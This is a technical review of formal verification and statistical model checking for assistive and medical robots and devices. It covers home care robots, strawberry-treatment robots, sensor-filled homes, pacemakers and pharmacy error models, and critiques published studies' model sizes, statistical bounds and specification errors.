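Hamilton and colleagues avoid the full MDP because of the computation it requires, but they give no timings. Their test mission has seven tasks that can be done in any order, so a joint model would need about $900 \times 2^7 = 115{,}200$ states. That is a third of the size of the anonymity-protocol model that took Storm about 16 seconds. One policy covers every position of the person, so the robot would need to recalculate it only when the map or the assumed behaviour changed. The case for separation is stronger if the model also includes the person's destination. Thirty possible destinations would bring it to about 3.5 million states, and since the robot can't observe the destination, the problem would become a POMDP.

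If the estimated chance of success falls below 0.9, the robot stops and can ask the person to move to one of four safe places. Hamilton and colleagues simulated 25,000 missions at each of 11 levels of unpredictability. The success rate fell from 99.8 per cent with a fully predictable person to about 88.5 per cent with a fully unpredictable one.

Missions in which the robot made five requests succeeded only 3 per cent of the time when the person was fully predictable, compared with 83 per cent at an unpredictability of 0.3. In the troublesome missions, the person was in the middle of the home, where many routes meet. A slightly erratic person eventually moved away, but a predictable one stayed there. The simulation counts ten consecutive steps of waiting as a failure, although waiting for someone to move is arguably the right behaviour.

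The success rate also covers only the robot's mission and leaves out the person's safety, which Hamilton and colleagues call the most important aspect of their research. Their criteria don't include near misses or distress. Even with a predictable person, the robot had to ask the person to move at least once in about 45 per cent of missions. The planner relies on the person cooperating and taking the shortest path, which someone with a physical or cognitive impairment may not be able to do.

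### How slowly can the robot go?

*Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* addresses a design choice rather than route planning. The home is an open floor of 7 by 7 squares, where a person wanders at random. The robot uses one unit of battery each time it moves and recharges in a corner. The designer wants the robot to be slow, for safety, but also prompt, so PRISM computes the probability of success for combinations of six speed limits and ten time limits.

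The query assumes the robot's best actions but the worst starting state. If the battery starts with more than five units, the paper finds three acceptable compromises: a speed limit of 4 with a time limit of 4 cycles, 3 with 5 cycles, or 2 with 6 cycles. The last is preferred in the paper because the robot moves most slowly. These compromises are more useful to a designer than a single probability because they show how much extra time each reduction in speed requires.

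The calculation can't show that moving more slowly reduces the risk of collision, because the modellers removed every action that would cause an immediate collision with the person. The preference for slowness is sensible, but it comes from outside the model. The reported probabilities are also for the best possible controller. A low probability therefore rules out a combination of limits, but someone would still have to build a controller that achieves a high one.

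The two positions, 26 battery levels and a timer that runs from 0 to 10 would allow about 690,000 combinations, not counting speed. One query took between 10 seconds and a minute on a laptop-class processor, so a design study that tests 60 combinations of limits at nine starting charges would need 540 queries and take 1.5 to 9 hours. The paper suggests sampling for larger problems. It also argues that relaxing a limit can never lower the probability of success. If so, an engineer can find the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable combinations with at most 15 queries instead of 60.

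The paper says that choosing the probabilities "may not be that simple" and will probably take evidence or expert knowledge, but it offers neither for the wandering person.

### Household rules and one person's habits

Care-O-bot uses 31 default rules to choose what to do. For instance, if the fridge door has been open for more than 30 seconds, the robot drives to the living room and announces that the door is open. Webster and colleagues checked four properties of these rules with SPIN, a model checker that does not handle probabilities.

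Their most useful result for scaling concerns how the person is modelled. In the simplest model, the person chooses one of six options each hour, such as watching television or sending the robot to the kitchen. To make this more realistic, the researchers used sensors to record one occupant for four days and 11 hours, and built richer models from the resulting log of 569 entries.

| Model of the person | Options | States | Time |
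|---|---|---|---|
| Simple choices | 6 | 302,160 | 9.9 s |
| Activities from the log | 26 | 1,122,836 | 107 s |
| Overlapping activities | 133 | 4,470,619 | 872 s |

These figures are for one property, that the robot eventually goes to the kitchen when told to. From the first row to the last, the number of states grew about 15-fold and the checking time 88-fold. The robot's rules stayed the same, so the whole increase came from how the person was modelled.

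The log contributed 22 activities that might overlap, which can combine in over four million ways. Webster and colleagues included only the combinations that occurred in the log. This is a clever way to shrink the model, but it leaves out anything the occupant didn't happen to do that week. A proof based on the resulting 133 options therefore doesn't cover changes in the occupant's behaviour, such as those caused by illness.

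They also tried replaying the log exactly, with no choices. The translation hit the 255-name limit of SPIN's input language, so they could check only the first 21 hours of the 107-hour log.

The formula for the medicine property is weaker than its description. Webster and colleagues say they proved that the robot will always remind the person to take their medication at 5 p.m., but the formula requires only that, after 5 p.m., the robot eventually believes that the medicine is due. A robot that never gave the reminder could still satisfy it.

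### Generating the model from a design

All these models took time to write by hand. Engineers can instead generate a model from a design they need anyway. RoboChart is a notation from the University of York for drawing a robot's software as state machines, with boxes for modes of operation and arrows for the transitions between them. In *Probabilistic modelling and verification using RoboChart and PRISM*, Ye, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2021) added to RoboChart a junction where an arrow splits into several branches whose probabilities sum to 1. They also wrote rules that RoboChart's software, RoboTool, uses to translate a whole drawing into a PRISM program.

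The translation has to spell out things that the drawing leaves implicit. In *RoboCertProb* (Ye and Woodcock, 2024), each state of the resulting Markov model includes the robot's own variables, a counter for the current position in each state machine, a lock that shows whether a transition is under way, and a variable for leaving a box that contains other boxes. If an arrow carries several actions in sequence, the model also passes through intermediate states between them. The extra variables multiply the number of states just as the robot's own variables do.

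Ye and Woodcock measured the effect on the voltage controller of an industrial painting robot. The design has no probabilities, so they could compare PRISM with FDR, a checker that uses a different translation and compresses the model as it goes.

| Property | PRISM: states | PRISM: building | PRISM: checking | FDR: states | FDR: total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1A | 690 million | 2.7 h | 1.2 s | 2,152 | 17 s |
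| P2 | 8.0 billion | 3.7 h | 6.2 s | 16,098 | 13 s |
| P4 | 2.2 billion | 1.0 h | 2.0 s | 22,767 | 26 s |

For P2, the PRISM model has about 500,000 times as many states as the compressed one. Ye and Woodcock attribute the difference to the intermediate states, PRISM's lack of a similar compression technique, and its semantics, which prevents the model from being built from separately reduced parts. FDR can't replace PRISM here because it can't analyse designs with probabilities. PRISM spent almost all of its time building the model, so a faster equation solver would hardly have helped.

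Hand translation can produce smaller models. Dixon and colleagues' Care-O-bot model has 130,593 states, while an earlier version that went through the modelling language had at least 652,573. They credit the control over detail that writing by hand gave them, but they also dropped short delays and changed how the surroundings behave, so hand translation may not account for the whole difference. They call translating by hand time-consuming and error-prone.

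An agricultural robot shows why people accept the larger models. It treats strawberry plants at night with ultraviolet light that can damage the eyes, so, like a care robot, it must detect people in time. The danger is greatest when it changes rows while someone approaches from the side. Ye and Woodcock say that the team first tried to write the PRISM model directly, but it was difficult to make the person, the detector and the robot each act at their own pace under a shared clock, and the program was only loosely connected to the design. They describe drawing the design in RoboChart as very straightforward.

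Adam, Ye and colleagues (2025) report in *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* that the generated model was "larger than initially expected", but do not give the number of states. The model was still manageable. RoboTool ran PRISM 229 times, which took a few minutes, according to Ye and Woodcock.

The probabilities are assumptions. A person in the middle zone steps into the danger zone, within three metres of the robot, with probability 0.3 if they are aware of the risk, 0.5 if they are less aware, and 1 if they are determined to reach the robot. A good detector notices people with probability 0.99 at each of two distances, and an average one with probability 0.4 at the longer distance and 0.7 at the shorter. Adam and colleagues conclude that the average detector cuts the risk by a factor of 10 and the good one by a factor of 100.

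A single check that misses 1 per cent of people would also be expected to give a factor of 100, so this result depends heavily on the assumed 0.99. The model treats detection in each zone as independent, but darkness or dark clothing could make the detector miss the same person twice. The formula also gives only the probability that the person is in danger at one particular time step. The probability that they are in danger at some point during the encounter is at least as high, and could be considerably higher. This may not matter much for choosing between detectors, but a safety case would need the probability for the whole encounter.

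### From a generated model to a safety argument

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable, in which evidence supports each claim. Regulators and customers in several industries expect one, and someone has to update it whenever the design changes. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automates much of this work for RoboChart designs. An engineer enters each requirement in a template. The software turns the requirement into a formal property, runs a suitable checker and attaches the result to the right claim. After a design change, it can repeat the process and replace the old evidence.

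One of the four examples is a robot that carries mail between eight offices and returns to a ninth location to recharge. Its drawing has 8 states and 11 transitions, while the PRISM model generated from it has 643,972 states and 1,405,869 transitions. A hand-written model might record the robot's location (9 values), its battery level (21) and its current job (113, counting whether it has collected the mail), for at most 21,357 states. By that estimate, the generated model is about 30 times larger, but each check still took only 40 to 44 seconds on a modest computer.

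Using a template takes about as long as working by hand the first time through. Filling one in takes 5 to 10 minutes per requirement, while Yan and colleagues estimate that writing the property by hand would take 3 to 10 minutes and updating the assurance case another 1 to 2. Templates save time when the design later changes, because the software can then repeat everything unaided. At the same rate, entering the dressing robot's 117 requirements would take 10 to 20 hours. Researchers spent ten weeks on those requirements, largely working out what they meant, which a template can't do.

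Automation can also attach valid evidence to a weak requirement. The mail robot's top-level claim is that it delivers the mail. One supporting requirement is that, for each office, the probability of running out of power there must be below 0.5. A robot that was certain to run out of power eventually, and equally likely to do so in each of the eight offices, would pass, because the probability for each office would be only 0.125. Another requirement is only that the robot avo
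id getting stuck in at least one possible course of events. The software checked both requirements correctly, but meeting them gives little assurance that the robot will deliver the mail.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are small. The four designs have between 5 and 25 states each as drawn, and 12 properties in total. The generated properties produced the same verdicts as the handwritten ones from earlier research, where those existed.

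Language models could do more of the writing. The systematic review *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026) discusses seven articles on generating models for model checking from sources such as plain-English plans and software diagrams. In one, the researchers corrected the models by hand before checking them. Yan and colleagues describe published work on a related task, translating requirements into temporal logic, as only partially accurate. That work covers only logics without probabilities. It also used older language models, so it is a poor guide to what current ones can do.

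Any accuracy figure for generated PRISM models will depend on what counts as correct. The published dressing program runs without errors but restarts the task after every abort, so it would pass a test that only checked whether programs run. A much stricter test is to compare the answers with those of an independently written model, as Yan and colleagues did for properties.

### One robot, two verdicts

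Comparing the two Care-O-bot studies can show how much the modeller's choices matter, because both start from the same robot's rules and they share several researchers. Webster and colleagues proved that if the person tells the robot to go to the kitchen, it eventually goes, but Dixon and colleagues checked the corresponding property and found it false.

Both results are correct for their models. Dixon and colleagues explain that in the earlier version of the first model, only the person's actions could trigger a rule, and the doorbell never rang. They instead let any sensor change at any moment and included the priorities between rules. The robot can interrupt a trip to the kitchen (priority 40) to answer the door (priority 70), so the checker finds a sequence of events in which the doorbell keeps the robot from ever reaching the kitchen. The medicine reminder is also interruptible and has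 priority 50, lower than the alert about the fridge door, so the same check would presumably fail for it.

A developer can act on that finding without probabilities by giving the reminder a higher priority. But the result is "false" whether the doorbell disrupts one trip in a thousand or every other trip. A probabilistic model could distinguish these cases if someone knew how often the bell rings.

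Hand-built case studies like these are good at finding specific faults and showing that a model of a given size can be solved. They are much weaker evidence about how far the method scales, because the authors can keep leaving things out until the model fits. Webster and colleagues are unusually open about this when they report stopping at 21 hours. More often, readers see only the final model. A collection of successful examples can't show whether four million states is close to the limit for such a home or far below it.

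In a stricter test, someone other than the modeller would decide what the model must cover. The hazard analysis for the dressing robot listed 146 hazards before anyone built a probabilistic model. A team could start with such a list for a mobile robot and report how many of the hazards its finished model can represent, the hours spent, and the size of every version the model checker could not solve.

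## Simulation studies: statistical model checking of robots, homes and devices

A model that is too large to check exhaustively may still be easy to simulate. Statistical model checking runs the model many times, drawing a random number wherever the model gives a probability, and counts how many runs meet the requirement. The simulator only stores the current state of one run, so simulating a home robot with 553 million possible states takes almost no memory.

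If $s$ of $n$ independent runs succeed, the estimate of the true probability $p$ is $s/n$. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages, limits the chance that this estimate is off by $e$ or more:

$$P\left(\left|\tfrac{s}{n} - p\right| \ge e\right) \le 2\exp(-2ne^2)$$

Setting the right-hand side to an acceptable risk $d$ and solving for $n$ gives the number of runs:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/d)}{2e^2}$$

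For an error of 0.01 and a 5 per cent risk of exceeding it, this comes to 18,445 runs. The formula doesn't include the number of states, so the number of runs is the same however large the model is. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many runs, about 1.8 million.

The bound is often too cautious. With $e$ and $d$ both at 0.05, it requires 738 runs, but UPPAAL's *Confidence Intervals*, a page of the tool's documentation, notes that 30 successes in a row put the probability between 0.9 and 1 with 95 per cent confidence. This follows from the "rule of three", by which the probability of failure is at most about $3/n$ after $n$ runs without a failure. Uppaal SMC therefore uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is calculated directly from the binomial distribution and needs fewer runs when the probability is near 0 or 1.

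*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) reports that many tools use statistical methods that give wrong results more often than their stated error rates. For example, the textbook normal approximation gives an interval of zero width after 30 successes in 30 runs, as if failure were impossible. Even the exact interval is valid only if the number of runs is fixed in advance. A tool that keeps simulating until the interval is narrow enough may be wrong somewhat more often than it states, unless it corrects for this.

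Averages are harder to estimate than probabilities because they may have no upper limit. Suppose that dressing takes 5 minutes in 999 cases out of 1,000, but in the remaining case the robot gets stuck for 10 hours. The true average is 5.6 minutes, yet 500 simulated runs have a 61 per cent chance of missing the long case and giving an average of exactly 5. A sound interval needs some limit on the total for a single run, and Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues investigate ways to find one.

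Simulation runs also have to end. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, simulation works particularly well for models without open choices and for questions about a limited period of time. Studies of biological processes often meet both conditions, and they spurred the development of statistical model checking.

### Rare harms

An error of 0.01 may be acceptable for a delivery that should succeed 90 per cent of the time, but it is too large for an injury that should happen less than once in 10,000 runs. If 18,445 runs contain no injury, the rule of three shows only that the probability of injury is below about 1 in 6,000. Showing that it is below one in a million takes three million runs without an injury.

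Estimating a small probability takes even more. To get within a fraction $r$ of the true value, with 95 per cent confidence, the simulator needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\,(1-p)}{r^2\,p}$$

Estimating a one-in-a-million probability of injury to within 10 per cent of its value requires 384 million runs. At a thousandth of a second each, they would take more than four days on one processor core.

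Importance sampling makes the harm more common in the simulation and then corrects for this. Suppose that someone lies injured without help only if the fall sensor misses the fall and the emergency button has a flat battery. Each has probability 0.001 and they are independent, so the true probability is one in a million. The engineer raises both probabilities to 0.5. A quarter of the runs now end in harm, and each of these counts as

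$$\left(\frac{0.001}{0.5}\right)^2 = 0.000004$$

of a run. The average is still one in a million, but about 1,150 runs are enough for an error of 10 per cent.

The engineer has to know which events to make more common. If most of the harm comes from a software crash that stays rare in the simulation, hardly any run will contain it, and the estimate will be too low but look precise. In long runs, the correction factors also multiply at every step, and a few very large products can dominate the result.

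Importance splitting doesn't change the model's probabilities. The simulator saves the runs that come close to harm and starts many new runs from those points. If 1 run in 1,000 has a near miss and 1 near miss in 1,000 causes an injury, the simulator can estimate the two figures separately and multiply them. This works only if the harm has recognisable warning stages, which a gradually tightening sleeve has but a sudden spasm may not.

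### Choices without probabilities

A simulator has to resolve every choice that the model leaves open. Uppaal SMC does this with default distributions, which Kunnappilly and colleagues describe. When several outputs are possible, it picks among them with equal probability. When a component may wait, it draws the waiting time from a uniform distribution if there is an upper limit and from an exponential distribution if there isn't. An engineer can easily overlook that these defaults are assumptions about the system.

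Simulating an unknown choice as a coin toss can change the verdict. When the five-state dressing model left open whether the wearer would help with a snag, its worst-case probability of completion was 0.879, below the required 0.9. A simulator that tosses a coin to decide whether the wearer helps gets a completion rate of 0.906, which passes. More runs would make that estimate more precise but would not reveal the worst case.

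Some tools search for good or bad policies instead of settling each open choice at random. They pick a set of policies at random, simulate each a few times, discard the clearly worse ones and use the remaining runs on the rest. *A Statistical Model Checker for Nondeterminism and Rare Events* (Budde, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2018) presents a simulation tool for open choices and rare harms. Uppaal has its own version, Stratego, for analysing strategies.

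Such a search gives only an upper bound on the worst-case probability of success. If it finds a policy under which dressing succeeds 85 per cent of the time, the worst case is no better than that, within statistical error, but a policy the search missed could be worse. Twenty yes/no decisions allow about a million policies, and if just one of them is disastrous, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 0.1 per cent chance of including it. The tool should also simulate the chosen policy again with new random numbers, because the lowest of 1,000 estimates is probably low partly by chance.

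### A robot that tires out its patient

Most care studies that use simulation do so because their models include quantities that change continuously, such as speed, battery charge or fatigue. A hybrid automaton describes such a system with a finite set of modes, such as "walking" and "resting", each with equations for how fast these quantities change. Conditions determine when the automaton may switch modes, and several automata can switch together by exchanging signals.

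No algorithm can decide for every hybrid automaton whether it ever reaches a given mode. Simulating one is straightforward, by advancing its equations in small time steps. These steps introduce an error that depends on their size, and the formula for the number of runs doesn't account for it.

Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, used three such automata to model a robot that leads a patient down a hospital corridor. The robot accelerates to 65 centimetres per second, cruises, and brakes. Its battery lasts about two and a half hours, draining more slowly between 80 and 20 per cent than above or below that range. The patient walks when the robot moves and rests when it stops.

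Fatigue $F$ runs from 0 (fully rested) to 1 (exhausted):

$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t} \ \text{ while walking}, \qquad F(t) = e^{-\mu t} \ \text{ while resting}$$

The first equation starts from full rest and the second from exhaustion. Both rates are 0.005 per second, so walking raises a rested patient's fatigue to 0.78 after five minutes and 0.99 after fifteen. The exact value after four minutes is 0.699. A simple simulator gives 0.700 with one-second time steps and 0.760 with one-minute steps.

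In this first model, the robot starts and stops at random and ignores the patient. Lestingi and colleagues asked how likely the patient is to pass out while the robot is moving. The probability was negligible for the first five minutes and passed 90 per cent after two hours. The experiment took about ten minutes on a two-core computer. They concluded that the robot's controller should monitor fatigue and let the patient rest.

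Almost any model of fatigue would lead to that advice, but the 90 per cent depends on a detail of this one. Under the walking equation, fatigue approaches 1 without reaching it, so a patient who started fully rested would never pass out. But in the automaton, how fast a patient tires depends only on how long the current walk has lasted, and the new fatigue is added to any left from before. A patient who sets off at 0.3 therefore reaches 1 after about four minutes. If fatigue closed a fixed share of the remaining gap to 1 each second, the same patient would be at 0.79 by then.

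### A real robot and virtual patients

*Specification, Stochastic Modeling and Analysis of Interactive Service Robotic Applications*, a later study by Lestingi, Zerla and colleagues, adds the missing controller as a fourth automaton. The controller stops the robot when the person is too tired or too far behind, and sends it to recharge when the battery is low. The people also behave in more varied ways, and may follow the robot, lead it, or wait for it to bring something. They ignore instructions with a set probability and sometimes start or stop walking for no reason. Each person's rate of tiring is drawn from a normal distribution for their age and health.

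This version does close a fixed share of the gap. After each interval $T$ of walking, fatigue becomes

$$F' = 1 - (1-F)\,e^{-\lambda T}$$

If $F$ is below 1, so is $F'$. The mission fails through exhaustion only when fatigue reaches 1, so this failure cannot occur in the model except through rounding errors. The success probability therefore mainly measures whether the mission finishes on time with enough charge. To assess the effect on the patient, a designer has to look at the fatigue estimates, which Lestingi and colleagues report separately.

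They compared the model with 337 runs of a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, in a university corridor. The person existed only in a simulator connected to the robot. The runs took about 64 hours, including resets and recharging. The table shows four of the comparisons.

| Task | Time limit | Success in the model | Success in the trials | Model runs | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot leads the person | 75 s | 0.952 ± 0.05 | 0.950 ± 0.05 | 29 | 110 |
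| Robot leads the person | 40 s | 0.433 ± 0.05 | 0.500 ± 0.10 | 395 | 110 |
| Robot follows the person | 35 s | 0.409 ± 0.05 | 0.395 ± 0.09 | 389 | 120 |
| Robot has almost no charge | 150 s | 0.000 ± 0.05 | 0.000 ± 0.05 | 29 | 107 |

Uppaal reports 0.952 in the first row because all 29 runs succeeded, which gives an interval from about 0.90 to 1 with a midpoint of about 0.95. It doesn't mean that the mission failed 5 per cent of the time in the model. The outcome in the last row was certain from the start, because the robot had two and a half minutes of charge left and the charging station was three and a half minutes away.

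The second row has the largest gap, 6.7 percentage points. Lestingi and colleagues report errors below 10 per cent, but this one is 13 per cent of the trial result. The gap isn't evidence that the model is wrong, because the trial result has a margin of error of 10 points. For the same reason, 110 trials would probably not have revealed a smaller mistake in the model.

The battery model's largest error was 0.54 per cent over a full cycle of discharging and recharging that Lestingi and colleagues had not used to fit the curve.

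The agreement on human behaviour is much weaker evidence, because the scripts that controlled the virtual person came from the same automata as the model. The scripts and the model therefore share assumptions about how people walk, tire and disobey. Lestingi and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments with real people. The trials do test whether the real robot moves, drains its battery and exchanges messages as the model predicts, but the model leaves out mechanical failures.

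### Longer missions

The same study covers three longer hospital missions. In the largest, the robot takes two patients to waiting rooms, fetches a medical kit for one doctor, accompanies another doctor to a cupboard and back, and finally brings each patient to a doctor's office. The model estimates a success probability of 0.92 within 1,500 seconds and 0.42 within 1,300. On a four-core computer with 8 GB of memory, the first estimate took 55 minutes to compute and the second took almost three hours.

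Simulation therefore has its own problem of scale, because each run of a long mission with several people takes time, and estimating an intermediate probability takes more runs than estimating one near 0 or 1. Reducing the margin from 0.05 to 0.01 would take 25 times as many runs, increasing the time from three hours to about three days.

Lestingi and colleagues ran each of these missions only five times with the robot. In one case the model predicted a success rate of 0.71, and three of the five trials succeeded. That result is compatible with any true rate from about 0.15 to 0.95, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the model.

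The most useful result compares two schedules for the largest mission. In the original schedule, a patient who tires easily reached an average peak fatigue of 0.60. Collecting this patient first gave them a longer rest in the waiting room and reduced the peak to 0.38. It also raised the chance of finishing within 1,300 seconds from 0.42 to 0.56, because the controller no longer had to stop the patient for a rest on the way. Both schedules rely on the same assumptions, so the comparison is more reliable than either number alone. It could still mislead if real patients recover much more slowly than the model assumes.

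Lestingi and colleagues also assessed whether their modelling language could express 41 service-robot scenarios published by others. They excluded 14 as outside their scope, including medication reminders that expect no response. They judged that the language could express 24 of the remaining 27, which is 89 per cent of the scenarios they considered relevant and 59 per cent of the full list. The exceptions involved exoskeletons and tasks such as comforting children. This is a fairer test of coverage than a single hand-picked example, but they decided which scenarios were relevant and built only three missions, which combine common elements of the 24.

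A designer can describe a mission in this language in fewer than 300 words, and a program generates the automata from that description. For the largest mission, 283 words replace 1,161 model elements. The word count is 24 per cent of the element count, although Lestingi and colleagues report 15.7 per cent. The saving looks substantial, but nobody timed a designer working with or without the language.

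### Homes full of sensors

Simulation can also help when nothing moves but many components may fail. Kunnappilly and colleagues designed three versions of a home for an older person with heart disease who lives alone and often falls.

| Design | Main parts | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | pulse and fall sensors, phone, cloud-based decision program | exhaustive (18 automata) |
| Intermediate | also blood pressure, movement and exercise sensors, and a controller in the home | none |
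| Full | also fire detection, a camera, robots and a voice interface, with decision programs both in the home and in the cloud | simulation (32 automata) |

For the minimal design, Uppaal proved that the caregiver gets an alert within 20 seconds of a detected fall, or of a high pulse when the person isn't exercising. With a limit of 10 seconds, the pulse requirement failed. These proofs assume that every component works.

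In the full design, components can fail temporarily or permanently. Uppaal SMC returned each result within four minutes. For most requirements, Kunnappilly and colleagues report a probability between 0.99975 and 1, with 99.8 per cent confidence, after 3,868 runs. That is too few runs to support such a high lower bound. Even if every run succeeded, the lower bound would be about 0.998, which allows roughly 1 failure in 600 runs, while the reported bound allows only 1 in 4,000. Supporting the reported bound would require about 25,000 runs without a failure.

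More seriously, the published fire query reverses its requirement. The requirement is that a detected fire leads to an alert within 20 seconds, but the query checks that whenever there is an alert, there is a fire and the alert came in time. A system that ignored every fire would therefore pass. A second query shows that alerts occur in nearly every run, but not that each fire causes one. The queries for falls and high pulse are reversed in the same way.

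PRISM checked a smaller model of the same home with the implication in the right direction: if there is a fire and the decision rules are working, an alert follows in time with probability at least 0.999. This check took about 2,000 seconds, and the one for a simultaneous fire and fall took 3,500. The PRISM analysis is more informative about whether a fire leads to a timely alert, although Uppaal SMC handled a much larger model in far less time.

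The failure rates are placeholders. Kunnappilly and colleagues say they did not choose them for any specific components. They state that each component is 99.98 per cent reliable, but in the published automaton for the decision rules, the weights for working, failing temporarily and failing permanently are 0.9998, 0.001 and 0.001, which add up to 1.0018. If the tool rescales them to add up to 1, the component fails ten times as often as stated.

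The result for the backup system shows why such numbers need a sanity check. Over 1,000 time units, the cloud program has to take over from the one in the home with probability between 0.01 and 0.04. Kunnappilly and colleagues call this "a safe value to assume for safety-critical systems". But a time unit in the deadlines is one second, so the period is only about 17 minutes. If the rate stayed constant, the program in the home would have a 58 to 97 per cent chance of failing permanently within a day.

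### Pacemakers and insulin pumps

Replaying a recorded heartbeat is a poor test of a pacemaker because a pacemaker changes the signals it reacts to, and a recording doesn't respond to the pacemaker. In one known fault, which a recording can't reproduce, a beat that the pacemaker triggers travels back to the upper chambers of the heart. The device treats it as a natural beat and triggers another, and the heart races.

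This is why Chen and colleagues connected their pacemaker model to a model of the heart. They adapted the heart model from an existing electrocardiogram model so that it produces a timed sequence of electrical signals. They were responding to a rise in safety alerts, recalls and deaths due to software errors in implanted devices.

Later work modelled the heart in more detail. Chen, Diciolla and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative verification of implantable cardiac pacemakers over hybrid heart models*, represent the heart and the device as hybrid automata that exchange signals, and engineers can plug in their own pacemaker design. The verification is approximate because the heart model is continuous. Chen, Diciolla and colleagues, in *A Simulink Hybrid Heart Model for Quantitative Verification of Cardiac Pacemakers*, model the heart at the level of its cells, in a widely used engineering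 simulator. This model adds random behaviour to the hybrid heart models that inspired it, and engineers can fit it to a patient's data.

Simulation also helps with choosing settings. Kwiatkowska and Mereacre varied two of a pacemaker's timing parameters, the delay between beats of the upper and lower chambers and the limit on how fast the device may pace the heart, and plotted the effect on battery charge over one minute of operation. A minute is enough to compare the energy use of different settings, but too short to find a dangerous rhythm that occurs once a month.

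Paoletti and colleagues study pacemakers that also respond to exertion. Some people's hearts don't speed up enough during exercise or stress, so the device estimates their activity from sensors and adjusts the pace. The right settings depend on many details of the patient, so a test with one average heart would not be enough.

Automated insulin delivery has a similar loop, in which a sensor measures glucose, a controller calculates a dose, and the dose changes the next reading. Meals and exercise also disturb glucose in ways the controller can't predict. The study of pump users' habits that Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe shows that this kind of model can include the patient's behaviour as well as their body. Rare harms are particularly difficult to estimate by simulation. If a dangerous drop in glucose happens on 1 night in 10,000, the standard 18,445 simulated nights will contain about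 two, too few to tell whether a new controller has halved the risk.

### Simulation compared with exhaustive checking

Each run of the full home-robot model has 60 one-minute steps, so 18,445 runs come to about 1.1 million steps. A laptop can simulate these in seconds, whereas solving the model exhaustively might take nearly nine hours. The simulation could also replace the ten battery levels with a continuous discharge curve with little extra computation.

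A simulation estimates one probability, from one starting state and under one policy, while the exhaustive calculation covers every state and finds the best or worst policy. So if the robot's situation changes, the stored result from the exhaustive calculation still applies, but a simulation has to start again.

Some requirements are also hard to check by simulation. The dressing robot's requirement on detecting collisions has one probability inside another. The outer probability must be exactly 1, which no finite number of runs can establish. Checking the inner probability, 0.9, would need a fresh set of runs from every point at which a collision is possible. If each of 18,445 runs had ten such points, and each point needed 18,445 new runs, the check would take about 3.4 billion new runs.

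An engineer can use both methods on one design. An exhaustive check of a small dressing model can find the wearer's most harmful pattern of responses, and a simulation can then test that pattern in a detailed model of the arm and sleeve. That pattern may not be the worst case for the detailed model, because another could be more harmful once the arm's exact movement is included.

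## Studies of people: how the care user enters the model

A simulation needs a rule for what the person does next, and an exhaustive check needs either such a rule or a list of everything the person might do. Most of the models so far contain invented people, such as an occupant who wanders at random or a patient whose fatigue follows an equation. Researchers can do better by asking an expert for probabilities, learning them from records, or borrowing a model from psychology. They can also leave the person's choices open and report the best and worst cases.

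### Turning an expert's ratings into error rates

Expert judgement is an attractive source of human error rates when nobody has measured them. *The Development of A Next-Generation Human Reliability Analysis* (Zheng, Bolton and colleagues) uses it to predict how often a US community pharmacy hands over a prescription with an error. Most of the people in the model are staff. The patient appears once, and notices a mistake with probability 12/33, a figure from an earlier study.

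One pharmacist, also a co-author, supplied the steps of the procedure and rated whether each of nine working conditions, such as noise, training and the number of things to do at once, helped performance, harmed it or made no difference. Six of the ratings vary with the task and three with the time of day. A standard method then gives a range of error probabilities based on how many conditions help and how many harm. The range is 0.000005 to 0.01 when four conditions help and none harm, and 0.01 to 0.5 when three harm and at most one helps.

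PRISM took between 3 seconds and about 7 minutes per property, so computing time was not an obstacle. The predicted chance that an error reaches the patient ranged from 0.001 to 2.9 per cent, a roughly 2,800-fold range. Zheng and colleagues summarise this range by its geometric mean, 0.054 per cent, and note that this is close to a published rate of 0.057 per cent. A simpler version of their method had earlier predicted 1.63 per cent, which they compared with a different published rate of 1.7 per cent. Because the two published rates differ about thirtyfold, these matches are weak evidence for either prediction.

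*Extended SAFPH℞ (Systems Analysis for Formal Pharmaceutical Human Reliability)*, a follow-up by Zheng, Bolton and Daly, kept the same procedure and ratings but tried two other standard ways of converting the ratings. For these, the expert also had to say how each task was most likely to go wrong.

| How the ratings become probabilities | Prescriptions predicted to have an error |
|---|---|
| Bottom of each range | 0.001% |
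| Geometric mean of the two overall results | 0.054% |
| Arithmetic mean of the two overall results | 1.4% |
| Top of each range | 2.9% |
| Standard rate for each type of mistake, scaled by the overall count of ratings | 6.1% |
| Standard rate for each type of mistake, scaled by each condition separately | 12.5% |

All six figures are based on one person's view of one procedure. Zheng and colleagues compared them, stage by stage, with observations from 50 pharmacies, and the arithmetic mean fitted best. Because the bottom of the range is negligible, this mean is practically half the top. It matched the observed rate almost exactly for entering the order (both 0.36 per cent), but was about 140 times too low for fetching the drug (0.004 per cent predicted, 0.56 per cent observed). They chose the mean using the same observations they judged it by, so it still needs to be tested on other pharmacies.

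The model's results are more convincing on where to add a check. If staff performed five tasks perfectly, 98 per cent of the errors that reach patients would disappear. Three of those tasks (printing the label, handing over the medicine and advising the patient) are not checked later in the procedure. The flow chart shows this weakness, and correcting it makes sense whether the true error rate is 0.05 or 5 per cent.

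### Learning habits from a month of records

Using records avoids having to convert opinions into numbers. In *A Data-Driven Behavior Modeling and Analysis Framework for Diabetic Patients*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2015), a different team from the pacemaker researchers, studied 55 insulin pump users with type 1 diabetes, aged 23 to 79, from one US clinic. Each supplied about a month of data from the pump and a glucose sensor. The pump suggests a dose at each meal, which the user can follow, raise or lower. Users can also take extra doses between meals to correct high glucose.

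Each user's model covers what they eat at different times of day, how far they trust the pump's suggestions, and when they take correction doses. Each model has 104 probabilities, too many to compare reliably across 55 people, so Chen and colleagues sorted the patients into three eating patterns, four trust patterns and three correction patterns. People in the largest trust group follow the suggested dose 92 per cent of the time, while those in another group raise it 73 per cent of the time.

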